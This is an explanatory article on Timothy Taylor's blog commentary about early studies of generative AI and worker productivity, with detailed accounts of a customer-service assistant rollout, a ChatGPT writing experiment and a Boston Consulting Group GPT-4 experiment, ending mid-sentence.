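# Timothy Taylor's summaries of early studies of generative AI at work

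## Timothy Taylor and how he reports research on AI and work

Timothy Taylor is the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, a quarterly of the American Economic Association, and writes Conversable Economist, a blog that explains economic research to general readers. One of his subjects is early research on how generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request, affects people's work. The first of these studies date from 2023 and covered customer-service agents, management consultants, and marketers, managers and other college-educated professionals doing writing tasks. Their best-known finding is that the less experienced or weaker workers gained the most.

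Taylor has been the journal's managing editor since before its first issue appeared in the summer of 1987. After a hundred issues, Taylor (2012) joked in *From the Desk of the Managing Editor* that universities count editing as neither teaching nor research, so they class it as "service", along with faculty committees and talks to the local Kiwanis club. He works from Macalester College in St. Paul, Minnesota. His biography on Conversable Economist lists a popular book, *The Instant Economist* (2012), an introductory college textbook and several recorded lecture courses. He has won awards voted by students at Stanford and the University of Minnesota for his introductory economics classes, according to Stanford's short profile, *Timothy Taylor*.

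Taylor also runs a reading column in the journal. Journal of Economic Perspectives' *Recommendations for Further Reading* is for teachers of undergraduate economics, and with occasional exceptions he picks articles that explain or pull together existing work over articles that report original research. His blog posts on AI show the same taste. Three of them, all from early 2026, are the basis for what follows about his views:

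- 16 February 2026: Conversable Economist's *Some Evidence on AI Productivity and Labor Markets* (2026), on a review of the research by Eric Fruits and Kristian Stout for the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank.
- 2 March 2026: a post on "Building pro-worker artificial intelligence", a paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution.
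- 30 March 2026: Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026), on an *Atlantic* interview with the mathematician Terence Tao.

Taylor reports no experiment firsthand in any of the three. When he passes on a finding about workers and AI, he is usually summarizing someone else's summary, so the details of who was in a study and how the researchers measured output are mostly missing.

### A worked example: the post of 2 March 2026

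Taylor's posts tend to open with a question or some economic history. He then names a document, with its publisher and date, quotes it at length, and adds a comment. Roughly half the words in the March post are quotation, which lets readers check his paraphrase against the original but leaves him little room for argument. He raises no objection to the paper.

He begins with jobs that technology ended. The United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, and then "the job just went away." Tractors were a major reason the number of American farmers fell in the first half of the twentieth century. Almost every village of any size had a blacksmith for much of the nineteenth century, but by 1900 too few remained for the census to give them their own category.

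Taylor offers his own job as a counterexample. He writes in Conversable Economist that the internet changed many of the tasks involved in running a journal, but the job survived and he probably got better at it. He can now check cited articles from his desk instead of walking to the library stacks, so he checks many more of them. He used the time he saved to edit more carefully.

Taylor uses these cases to distinguish tools that replace workers outright, as automatic switching replaced the operators, from tools that make workers more productive or create jobs nobody had imagined. He organizes the post around this distinction and regards the split between the two as a key issue for AI.

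The distinction is useful but not clear-cut, as Taylor's tractor example shows. A tractor makes a farmer far more productive, but it also means that a country needs fewer farmers. If a tool raises output per hour by 15% and the amount of work stays fixed, that work takes about 13% fewer hours, and somebody may lose a job even though the tool helped everyone who used it. If lower costs bring in enough extra work, employment can hold steady or grow. Taylor's article-checking fits the second case, because there was always more checking worth doing. Measuring only output per hour does not show which case applies.

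Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities." In the passages Taylor quotes, they argue that AI can be such a technology because a tool that assists a person can be useful even if it is much less reliable than a tool that works alone must be. A tool working alone has to be nearly flawless almost all the time; nobody would accept a spreadsheet that made up values or a robotic surgeon that froze during a bypass. But a stethoscope helps a doctor diagnose better, and a laser level helps a builder frame a squarer house than they could by eye. They reason that because AI does not follow fixed rules as a conventional program does, it is less trustworthy on its own and more valuable as a collaborator. They grant that AI will simply replace the expert in some cases, but expect this to be less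 common.

The argument's weakness is that it depends on AI staying unreliable. As AI becomes more accurate, employers would let it do more tasks alone. The accuracy they require varies by task, since a firm will tolerate more mistakes in a first reply to a customer than in surgery. So the argument is more useful for explaining why a given job has survived so far than for predicting whether it will last.

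The stethoscope comparison has a problem too. In his post of 30 March, Taylor complains, following Tao, that AI tools are bad at expressing how confident they are in an answer. Tao told the *Atlantic* that an AI usually gives no good indication of its confidence, or else claims to be completely certain. Unlike a stethoscope, an AI assistant offers a diagnosis, and the person using it has to know when to disbelieve it. Experienced workers can often do that from memory, but novices, who get the largest measured benefits from the technology, may not be able to.

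Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also worry that business habits and incentives will push firms toward AI that substitutes for workers, and they want the public sector to counter this. They note that the US corporate tax code treats spending on machinery more favorably than spending on training. Taylor was struck by their example of a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic health records. Adoption rose from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade. This is good evidence that governments can speed up the spread of a technology, but it doesn't show whether they can steer its design so that it helps workers instead of replacing them, which is a harder question.

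### What Taylor takes from the evidence

The February post deals more directly with research on output. Taylor opens it by calling the evidence on AI, jobs and productivity "pretty thin", partly because the tools are so new and change so fast. Citing Fruits and Stout, he reports that most forecasts follow from the forecaster's assumptions about how many tasks AI will affect, how fast firms will adopt it, and whether it will replace workers or assist them. These assumptions can even produce a "J-curve", in which productivity dips while firms reorganize, then rises well above where it started.

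Fruits and Stout find some patterns in the studies so far, which cover call centers, accountants, law students, software developers and translators. According to Conversable Economist, the studies consistently show substantial gains in the quantity and quality of output on particular tasks, though the gains vary a great deal, even between tasks that look alike. A tool may be reliable only up to some level of complexity, and people who have seen it succeed start using it on tasks where it fails. Several of the studies therefore recommend set procedures for checking its output.

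Fruits and Stout also describe what they call "skill compression," a pattern in which AI raises the output of lower-performing workers most and so narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers in the same job. They write that this pattern recurs across productivity studies. Taylor is more cautious, saying that AI tools "may" bring the biggest benefit to workers with less experience or skill.

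Taylor then conjectures that if AI makes young workers more productive, firms may need fewer of them, which might help explain some evidence of falling employment among the young in jobs exposed to AI. This could be right, but firms might just as easily hire more novices if they perform almost as well as veterans for a novice's pay. The conjecture holds only if the amount of work is more or less fixed or firms have some other reason to prefer veterans. A simpler explanation would be that AI does the beginners' tasks by itself.

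The employment pattern has become stronger since Taylor wrote. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP and reported in August that the gap for young workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had widened to 19%. They did not find widespread displacement. These records show who has a job, but they don't establish whether Taylor's mechanism explains the gap.

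Taylor's most important caution is that researchers have not picked jobs at random but have studied those where large gains seemed plausible. He says it would be "clearly incorrect" to extend their results to the whole economy. For example, if AI raises output by 15% in jobs that make up a tenth of all working hours and has no effect elsewhere, the gain across all hours is around 1.5%.

The rest of the post is about business formation. AI seems to be contributing to a surge in new companies, which have fewer employees than start-ups used to have because founders can use software for some of the work that once required an employee or a cofounder. It is unknown how many will survive, and their growth depends on finance, regulation, trained workers and electricity. Taylor ends by saying that he doesn't think anyone has a clear sense of what AI tools will be in five to ten years, but he strongly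 suspects that no country can avoid them and stay rich, since average living standards rise in the long run only when output per worker does. He adds that such growth nearly always requires change, which is sometimes disruptive.

### How the studies measure a gain

Productivity in this research means output per hour of work, and each study measures output differently. A call center can count the customer problems an agent resolves in an hour. For a press release or a business plan, researchers need to time the work and have someone grade it.

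Measuring how workers perform with a tool is easier than knowing how the same workers would have done without it. Comparing users with non-users is not enough, because people who take up a new tool early may be more able or more ambitious to begin with. In a randomized experiment, researchers assign people by chance to get the tool or go without. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so the researchers can credit a later difference to the tool. The studies of writing tasks and of consultants worked this way. Such experiments usually lose some realism, because the researchers set the tasks and the experiments are short.

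The customer-service study followed agents at their real jobs. Different agents got the AI assistant on different dates, and those still waiting served as a comparison. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, an account by two of the researchers, reports that about 1,300 of more than 5,000 agents received the assistant. The assistant was built on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word.

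To turn a rollout into an estimate, economists use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose agents with the tool go from 2.0 problems solved per hour to 2.6, while agents without it go from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. Something other than the tool, perhaps an easier run of calls, presumably lifted everyone by 0.2. The estimated effect is what remains:

(2.6 − 2.0) − (2.2 − 2.0) = 0.4 problems per hour.

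The comparison assumes that without the tool, both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can observe that directly, but the months before the tool arrived offer a partial check. In a chart of customer-service agents in NBER's *Measuring the Productivity Impact of Generative AI* (2023), the estimated effect stays close to zero in the months before the assistant arrived, jumps to about 0.3 problems per hour on its arrival and reaches 0.6 three months later. If the agents who were about to get the assistant had already been improving faster than the others, the estimate would have started rising earlier. The check cannot rule out the effect of another change at the same time, such as a new manager.

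Most of the early results first appeared as working papers, which economists circulate before a journal has accepted them, and the figures can change between versions. *Generative AI at Work*, the customer-service study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), reported an average gain of 14% among 5,179 agents in its November 2023 version and 15% among 5,172 agents a year later. The revision is trivial, but it explains why two accurate summaries of the same study can disagree.

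### Why the results were a surprise

Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2024) note in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect the Skill Premium* that the wages of less-educated workers in the United States fell relative to those of more educated workers over the 1980s and 1990s, and have shown little sign of recovering since. Many economists attribute much of this decline to earlier computer technology. Conventional software follows explicit instructions, so it was suited to routine clerical work and could replace the people who did it. It helped engineers and financial analysts get more quickly to the parts of their jobs that needed judgment.

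Computers made economic hierarchies steeper. Autor (2024) recalls in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that enthusiasts had hoped computers would flatten them by giving everyone access to information. He explains that information is only an input to decisions, and a small class of experts makes those decisions. When information becomes easier to get, the people who know what to do with it become more valuable. He thinks AI could work differently because it can combine information and rules with acquired experience, and so could let people with less formal expertise make some of the experts' decisions.

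In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) warned in a Project Syndicate commentary that companies would use generative AI instead of hiring people to deal with angry callers. They said this would mean fewer entry-level jobs and fewer chances to start a career, "continuing a trend established by earlier digital technologies." The first draft of the customer-service study appeared two months later. It found that software made human agents, especially novices, more productive in the same occupation Acemoglu and Johnson had used as their example.

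That result does not refute the warning, because the study measured the output of agents who had jobs, while Acemoglu and Johnson were writing about how many such jobs there would be. The contrast with the 1980s and 1990s is also less direct than it looks. The older research compared the wages of people with more and less education across the economy, whereas skill compression is a narrowing of the gap in output between stronger and weaker workers in the same job. The two gaps can move in opposite directions, so call-center agents could become more equal in output during the same years that their pay fell further behind that of software engineers.

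## A study of customer-service agents using an AI assistant

The agents in *Generative AI at Work* answered technical questions by text chat for a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. Some worked for the company directly and others for outsourcing companies, mostly in the Philippines. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. Half of the chats were about payroll and taxes or account access, but a customer might also ask how to deduct child support from an employee's wages.

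Agents differ a lot in how well they solve customers' problems. The best ask more questions before offering a fix, which takes more time at the start but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. New agents need months to get good, and many leave before then. Industry estimates put turnover in contact centers at about 60% a year. Managers coached each agent once a week, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the managers were short of time and often just pointed to a bad performance number and told agents to be faster, without explaining how.

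### The assistant and its rollout

An outside AI firm supplied the assistant, which it had built on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. During a chat, the assistant showed the agent, but not the customer, suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. The agent could send, edit or ignore each suggested reply. The assistant offered nothing on topics with too few past examples.

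The company began in August 2020 with a pilot of about 50 agents, randomly giving the tool to about half of them. The main rollout came that fall and winter. Agents first had to take a three-hour online class taught by only two people, and the company had capped its budget for the tool. To avoid leaving customers waiting, managers sent teammates to different classes, so people in the same office doing the same work got the assistant at different times. The average share of a team with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. The data cover 3 million chats, 1.2 million of them handled by 1,636 agents after getting access, compared with about 1,300 agents in the researchers' earlier account.

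### How much output rose

The main measure is the number of customer issues an agent resolves per hour. Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Part of this difference existed before the tool, because the agents who got it were already resolving 2.0. After adjusting for month and location, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.47 issues per hour, or 24%. When they also adjust for lasting differences between agents and for each agent's growing experience, the estimate falls to 0.30, or 15% of a starting average of 1.97.

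The gain was mostly in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes (8.5%) shorter, and agents handled about 15% more of them per hour. The second figure is larger because agents can run several chats at once, and they apparently ran more at a time. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The improvement also came quickly. In *Generative AI boost can boost productivity without replacing workers*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Brynjolfsson said he was surprised not to see the initial dip that new technology often causes while firms retrain people and change their processes. This may be because the company had little to reorganize. Agents took one class and went back to the same job. In the 2024 version of the study, output jumps in the first month, rises slightly in the second and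 then stays level, a flatter path than the one in NBER's 2023 chart.

Two sets of headline figures are in circulation. The current ones come from the version that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2025.

| | 2023 working paper | 2025 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the data | 5,179 | 5,172 |
| Average gain | 14% | 15% |
| Gain for less skilled and newer agents | 34% | about 30% |
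| Most skilled agents | Minimal gain; quality may fall | Small gain in speed; small decline in quality |

The newer version also includes a figure of 36%, but for a narrower group. The researchers ranked agents on speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over three months, then split them into fifths. The bottom fifth resolved 0.5 more issues per hour, an increase of 36%. The top fifth had no significant gain on this measure, and their resolution rate and customer ratings fell slightly. Among agents of equal skill, those in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, while those with more than a year on the job showed no gain.

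Some of this could be luck. An agent who ranks last after a few bad months will probably do better in the next few, with or without the software, and a top agent will probably do worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by splitting agents into thirds and plotting their raw output. Output rose in all three groups after agents got the assistant, whereas luck alone should have lowered it in the top third. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but raw output also rises with experience, which could mask a small effect of luck.

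To see what skill compression means here, suppose a novice resolves 1.5 issues per hour and a veteran resolves 2.5. The assistant raises the novice's output by 34%, the 2023 figure, and does nothing for the veteran:

- Novice with the assistant: 1.5 × 1.34 ≈ 2.0
- Gap before: 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0
- Gap after: 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5

With the current figure of 30%, the novice reaches 1.95 and the gap is 0.55. With either figure, the novice's output rises from 60% of the veteran's to about 80%, and the veteran's output does not fall.

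Taylor does not discuss this study by name in either of his early 2026 posts on AI and jobs. The February post mentions call centers only in passing, and the March post, Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), leaves the study out. He gives neither version of its figures and does not address its evidence on learning or turnover. He raises no doubts specific to the study, but his general warning that researchers have studied jobs where large gains seemed plausible applies well to it. Few employers have material for training an assistant as good as this company's, which included years of written conversations on a fairly narrow set of subjects and a record of which ones ended well.

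### Why weaker agents gained most

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spreads the habits of strong agents to weak ones. The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. The company keeps transcripts of past chats, with a record of how long each took and whether the agent solved the problem.
2. The AI firm trains the model on these transcripts and gives extra weight to chats by top performers. The model learns which questions and phrases tend to lead to a solution. Some of this is tacit knowledge, meaning things people know how to do but could not write down in a manual.
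3. When a new customer describes a problem, the model suggests replies in the same vein to whichever agent has the chat.
4. A weak agent gets a reply they might not have thought of. A strong agent gets something close to what they were about to type anyway.

The researchers' first piece of evidence is how quickly new agents improved. All of them began by resolving about 1.8 issues per hour. Those who never had the assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from their first day took two months and were above 3 after five months. Another group got access after five months, and they improved at the ordinary pace until then and faster afterward. The assistant clearly gave agents some of the improvement that normally comes with experience. But they may have been copying answers without learning anything, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided the phrase "learning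 curve" in an earlier draft.

Outages are a better test of learning, because agents had to work without the assistant for minutes or hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much load it could take. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. Those who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before, but those who had used it for three months were. The benefit was also confined to agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start.

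The outage results are good evidence that some agents learned, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working normally, and a larger reduction during outages would be strange. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and customers may have brought different problems on those days. The researchers also had no data on whether individual chats solved the customer's problem, so they could not tell if agents' faster work during outages was equally good.

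Agents who took more of the advice gained more. On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions they received. The fifth who followed the fewest in their first month still became about 10% more productive, compared with close to 25% for the fifth who followed the most. We would expect this if following the suggestions raised productivity, but it could also be that the agents with the most to gain chose to follow them. The researchers reply that even skeptical agents seem to have come to find the advice useful, since those who initially followed less than 20% of suggestions had raised that rate by more than half by the fifth month. But top agents also followed more suggestions over time, even though the advice did little for their speed and their quality fell slightly, so people may follow advice because it saves effort.

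The wording of the chats changed too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored how similar agents' messages were, from 0 for unrelated text to 1 for the same meaning. Without the assistant, the score between strong and weak agents was 0.55 and stayed steady over time. With the assistant, it rose to 0.61. A strong agent's own messages from before and after the tool's arrival scored only 0.67. Weak agents changed their wording more than strong ones, which fits the idea that they were moving toward the strong agents' style. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since messages also change when customers ask about different things.

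Part of the gain has a simpler explanation. Agents' English became clearer and more idiomatic, especially in the Philippines, and GPT-3 could write fluent American English before it was trained on any of this company's chats. The AI firm had also trained the assistant to favor empathetic replies, and the links to technical documents would have saved agents some searching. None of these benefits depends on copying the company's best agents. To measure how much the best agents' example added, the researchers would have needed a second assistant trained without extra weight on those agents' chats.

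With the assistant, chats became about 10% shorter for the most common problems, 14% shorter for moderately rare ones and 11% shorter for the rarest. Even a novice knows how to reset a password, and the model had few examples of the rarest problems to learn from. The assistant also saved more time on problems that a particular agent had seldom met. It evidently filled gaps in what agents knew, but these results also leave open whether that knowledge came from colleagues' old chats or from a manual.

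### Customers' tone and staff turnover

Support agents often deal with customers who swear or type in capitals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software to rate the tone of messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Customers' average tone improved by 0.18 once an agent had the assistant, a large change equal to half a standard deviation. Agents' own tone hardly changed because it was already very positive. Customers asked to speak to a manager in about 6% of chats, and these requests fell by almost a quarter.

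After some chats, the company asked customers whether they would recommend the agent, but the average score did not change after agents got the assistant. The assistant may have made conversations more pleasant without making customers happier with the outcome. The score was already high, though, and may be too crude to pick up a modest improvement.

Among agents with less than six months on the job, the rate of quitting was about 10 percentage points lower with the assistant, against a baseline of 25%. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on output. An agent leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare the same person before and after getting the assistant, and managers may have given it to people they expected to stay. If the effect is real, it would matter to employers, since replacing an agent in the United States costs an estimated $10,000 to $20,000.

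### Limits of the study

Managers decided which agents got the assistant and when, so access was not random. Comparing agents with their own past performance accounts for lasting differences between them, but not for the possibility that managers picked people who were about to improve anyway. The researchers therefore ran another analysis based on when the first person on each agent's team got access, since a manager's view of one agent is less likely to affect that date. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 issues per hour. Favoritism therefore probably did not create the effect, but the gap between the estimates suggests that the 15% figure is less precise than it sounds.

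The randomized pilot was too small to be conclusive, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data identifying its control group. They instead compared the 22 agents who got the tool with all those who had not yet received it, and found gains similar to those in the main rollout.

These results come from one tool at one company, used in text chat. Agents on the phone have less time to read suggestions. The company's product was also fairly stable, so an answer that worked last year usually still worked. Where products or rules change fast, an assistant that learns from old conversations could give outdated advice. GPT-3 is also long out of date, and a stronger model might help experienced agents more or answer customers without an agent.

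The researchers had no data on wages, total hiring or the kind of people the company hired. They calculate that the company could have handled the same number of issues with 12% fewer working hours, but better service might also lead more customers to ask for help. The effect on pay is just as uncertain. Bonuses for speed and for resolving issues made up an estimated 20% to 40% of a typical agent's earnings. Managers thought the assistant had probably raised these bonuses, but said that companies commonly raise the targets when too many agents meet them.

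### Should top agents be paid for their examples?

Higher targets would be hardest on the top agents, who gained the least from the assistant. They also supplied many of the conversations it learned from, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in 2023 that workers like them generally get no pay for this. A company could answer that it already pays agents for their chats and may use the transcripts as it likes.

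There is a practical case for paying top agents as well as a moral one. If they accept the assistant's suggestions more often, they will come up with fewer solutions of their own, and later versions of the model will have less to learn from when new problems appear. This had not happened by the end of the study. Agents who joined later, and so used a more recent version, gained about as much in their first month as earlier ones had. But the data cover only a short period and a stable product, so the problem may not have had time to show up.

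Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to reward agents for contributing to the assistant's training, but they don't propose a scheme. Paying for every transcript would not give agents a reason to come up with anything new, since they could earn the money by repeating the assistant's suggestions. A bonus for solving problems the assistant handles badly would make more sense, though the company would have to work out who found each solution first. One manager told the researchers that some contact centers already have skilled agents review the assistant's suggestions and write better ones. Treating this as a separate job would at least make the work easier to count and pay for.

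## Experiments with professional writers and management consultants

The call-center assistant was trained on one company's chats, and managers decided who got it. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, then doctoral students in economics at MIT, tested the public version of ChatGPT, which was closer to what an ordinary office worker had in early 2023. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports their randomized experiment.

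They recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. About two-fifths were managers, and the rest were marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts and human resource professionals. Participants had about ten years' experience on average. Each did two writing tasks from their own occupation, each meant to take 20 to 30 minutes. MIT News' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks* gives examples, including an email about a company reorganization and a plan for deciding which customers should get phone notifications.

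Everyone did the first task without help from the researchers. Half then signed up for ChatGPT, got some guidance on it and were told they could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor that hardly any of them used, so that both groups had a similar chore between tasks.

Three experienced people from the writer's occupation graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing whether the writer had used ChatGPT. Their grades were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.44 between two graders' marks for the same text (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none).

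### What ChatGPT did for the writers

On the second task, the group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. The group with it took about 11 minutes less, a reduction of 40%. That sounds like a 40% rise in productivity, but the rise is larger. Suppose a document used to take ten minutes and now takes six:

- Before: 60 ÷ 10 = 6 documents per hour
- After: 60 ÷ 6 = 10 documents per hour
- Gain: 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67, or 67% more documents per hour

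The 15% gain in the customer-service study was already a gain in output per hour, so the figure to set beside it is 67%.

Grades rose by about 0.7 points from an average of 3.8, or 18%. This percentage is less meaningful than the one for time because it depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. If the grades had run from 0 to 6, the same improvement would have been 25%. On either scale, grades improved and the work took less time.

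These figures probably understate what ChatGPT did for people who used it, because only about 80% of those offered it used it on the second task, while 10% to 20% of the other group used it without being asked. More people dropped out of the ChatGPT group (11%, compared with 6%), which could have biased the results if the weakest writers left. Noy and Zhang found that adjusting for this made little difference.

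### Did the gap between writers narrow?

People who score low on a first task tend to do better on the next, and high scorers worse, with or without a new tool, because scores partly reflect luck. This regression to the mean, which was also a problem in ranking the customer-service agents, complicates testing for skill compression by measuring how much the low scorers improved with ChatGPT.

The group without ChatGPT shows how much of this to expect. In that group, each extra point on the first task predicted 0.41 extra points on the second. With ChatGPT, it predicted only 0.14. Take two writers whose first grades were 2 points apart:

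- Expected gap on the second task without ChatGPT: 2 × 0.41 ≈ 0.8 points
- Expected gap with ChatGPT: 2 × 0.14 ≈ 0.3 points

Most of the original gap disappears without any AI, so only the further fall from 0.8 to 0.3 can be attributed to ChatGPT. In a study of ChatGPT users alone, the tool would have appeared to cause the whole 1.7-point fall, more than three times its 0.5-point effect.

The compression is still large, since ChatGPT removed about two-thirds of the gap that would otherwise have remained. In the March 2023 working paper, Noy and Zhang (2023) reported figures of 0.49 and 0.25 from data on 444 people, which means ChatGPT removed about half of the gap. Part of the difference probably comes from the method. The working paper averaged each person's grades, which cancels some of the noise, while the published version compares grades given by the same grader. The time saved also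 rose slightly, from 37% in the working paper to 40% in the published version.

ChatGPT narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers in quality but not in speed. Writers with low first grades gained 1 to 2 points, while the grades of those who started high stayed about the same. Both groups saved around ten minutes. A good writer with ChatGPT could therefore produce many more documents of the same quality, whereas the top fifth of customer-service agents had no significant gain in issues resolved per hour.

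The writers' grades became more alike with ChatGPT because most of them handed in its text with few changes or none. Those who said they had edited it were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and much of what they did was superficial, such as filling in a placeholder. Longer editing did not bring higher grades. Graders scored raw ChatGPT output as highly as the texts people had submitted with its help.

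The share of the ChatGPT group who said they submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited is 68% in the working paper but 33% in the published version, where another 53% said they edited it first. The conclusion rests more on the grades and the researchers' minute-by-minute snapshots of each text than on these self-reports.

Noy and Zhang also checked whether ChatGPT especially helped people with good ideas who write badly. People whose writing was weak compared with their other skills did not gain unusually much. A larger gain would have been appealing, because it could have let such people enter jobs that their writing now keeps them out of.

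In the customer-service study, agents seemed to learn something from the assistant that they retained during outages. The writing experiment provides no such evidence. It looks more like automation with a worker still present, so it is hard to place in Taylor's split between tools that replace workers and tools that help them. The participants produced more per hour, but an employer who saw that their editing added nothing might question whether it needed so many of them. The working paper warned that demand for such workers could fall, while the published version leaves the question open.

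### How far the writing result carries

The tasks suited ChatGPT because they were short, the instructions contained everything the writer needed, and the graders wanted clear, persuasive and fairly generic prose. Many real assignments are vaguer, and the writer has to work out what the client or boss wants. In a survey two weeks after the experiment, about a third of those not using ChatGPT said it wasn't useful in their work, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. Two months after the experiment, 42% of those who had been offered ChatGPT were using it in their jobs each week, compared with 27% of the others.

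Nobody checked the texts for factual errors. Noy and Zhang thought fact-checking open-ended research would cost too much and simple look-up questions would feel artificial. A fluent press release with an invented statistic could therefore have earned a high grade. Noy told MIT News that the time savings could be smaller in real jobs because people would have to check facts and write their own prompts. If this extra work took five minutes per document, the saving would fall from 11 minutes to 6, and the gain in documents per hour from about 67% to 29%.

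The way participants were paid may also have affected the results. They received $10 plus up to $14 depending on their grades, so they had good reason to produce something graders would like and move on. Salaried workers may care more about looking busy or developing their own style, and ChatGPT helps less with either. However, participants who could earn an extra $3 for excellent work (a grade of 6 or 7) saved about as much time as those who couldn't.

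Taylor does not list professional writers or management consultants among the workers studied in his February 2026 post. He does caution readers about how researchers choose which jobs to study. That caution applies closely to the writing experiment but to only half of the consulting experiment, because in the other half the researchers looked for work where AI would do harm.

### The consulting experiment

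In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The firm accepts around 1% of applicants, so even the weaker participants were highly skilled by most standards. The experiment, run in 2023, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A working paper came out that September, and *Organization Science* published the later version.

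The "jagged frontier" of the title is the boundary between what AI does well and badly. It is jagged because it does not match people's sense of what is hard. The language models of the time were good at coming up with ideas, which many people find difficult, but unreliable at basic arithmetic. A consultant could get excellent help with one step of a project and bad advice on the next, even if both seemed equally difficult.

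The researchers split the consultants between two assignments, one on each side of this boundary. Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with training videos and documents on how to write good prompts. The bottom 5% of performers lost a form of recognition that counts toward annual bonuses, and supervisors were told about the top 20%.

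For the assignment inside the frontier, consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. The 18 tasks included proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the footwear market into segments, drafting a press release and writing a memo to inspire employees. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do these tasks well from simple prompts. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10.

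The assignment outside the frontier was a single business case, in which consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe project (18 tasks)** | | | |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Average quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
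| **Business case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks on average and were 25.1% faster, the same figures as in the 2023 working paper. By the same calculation as for the writers, that speed means about a third more tasks per hour. Dell'Acqua and colleagues now put the gain in quality at 32%, down from about 40% in the working paper.

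Even the 32% gain depends on who does the grading. Design students with experience in footwear graded all 18 tasks and found larger gains, of 36% to 39%. When design students rated the shoe ideas one at a time, for creativity alone, the gain was only 12% to 14%. GPT-4's grades showed a gain of 17% to 19%, partly because it gave higher grades to work done without AI. Every set of grades favored the work done with AI, which is good evidence that it was better, but there is no single correct figure for the size of the gain.

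### Did weaker consultants gain more?

The consulting study is often cited for the 2023 working paper's finding that consultants in the bottom half on the baseline exercise improved by 43% with AI, and those in the top half by 17%. The 2026 version keeps the conclusion but no longer gives these percentages in its discussion of skill.

These are weaker evidence of skill compression than the writing experiment's figures, because they compare AI users with their own earlier scores and leave out the consultants who worked without AI. Regression to the mean could produce much the same pattern. Imagine consultants who are all equally able and would normally score 4.5. On the baseline exercise, half are unlucky and score 4.0, and half are lucky and score 5.0. AI then lifts everyone to 5.8:

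- Bottom half: 5.8 ÷ 4.0 = 1.45, an apparent gain of 45%
- Top half: 5.8 ÷ 5.0 = 1.16, an apparent gain of 16%

The true gain is 29% for everyone, yet the apparent gains almost exactly match the well-known ones. Real consultants differ in ability, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But the baseline was a poor guide to later performance. Among all the consultants on the shoe project, an extra point on the baseline predicted only 0.17 extra points on the main tasks, after allowing for which group they were in. AI may have partly weakened this link, since two-thirds of them were using it. Calculating the link separately for people with and without AI, as Noy and Zhang did, would show whether it had.

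Consultants in both the top and bottom halves scored higher with AI than at baseline. Regression to the mean should have pulled the top half's scores down, so their gain suggests that AI did help strong consultants with the shoe project, as it helped strong writers work faster.

### The case that AI got wrong

The business case included a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. When given all of this material and the instructions, GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong brand. Consultants could identify the right brand by reading the interviews carefully, and 84.5% of the consultants working without AI chose correctly.

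With AI, the share fell to 70.6%, or 60% for those who had also had training. The average loss is 19 percentage points. The abstract of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* says that AI users were "19% less likely" to be correct, but the body of the article gives percentage points, and the arithmetic agrees:

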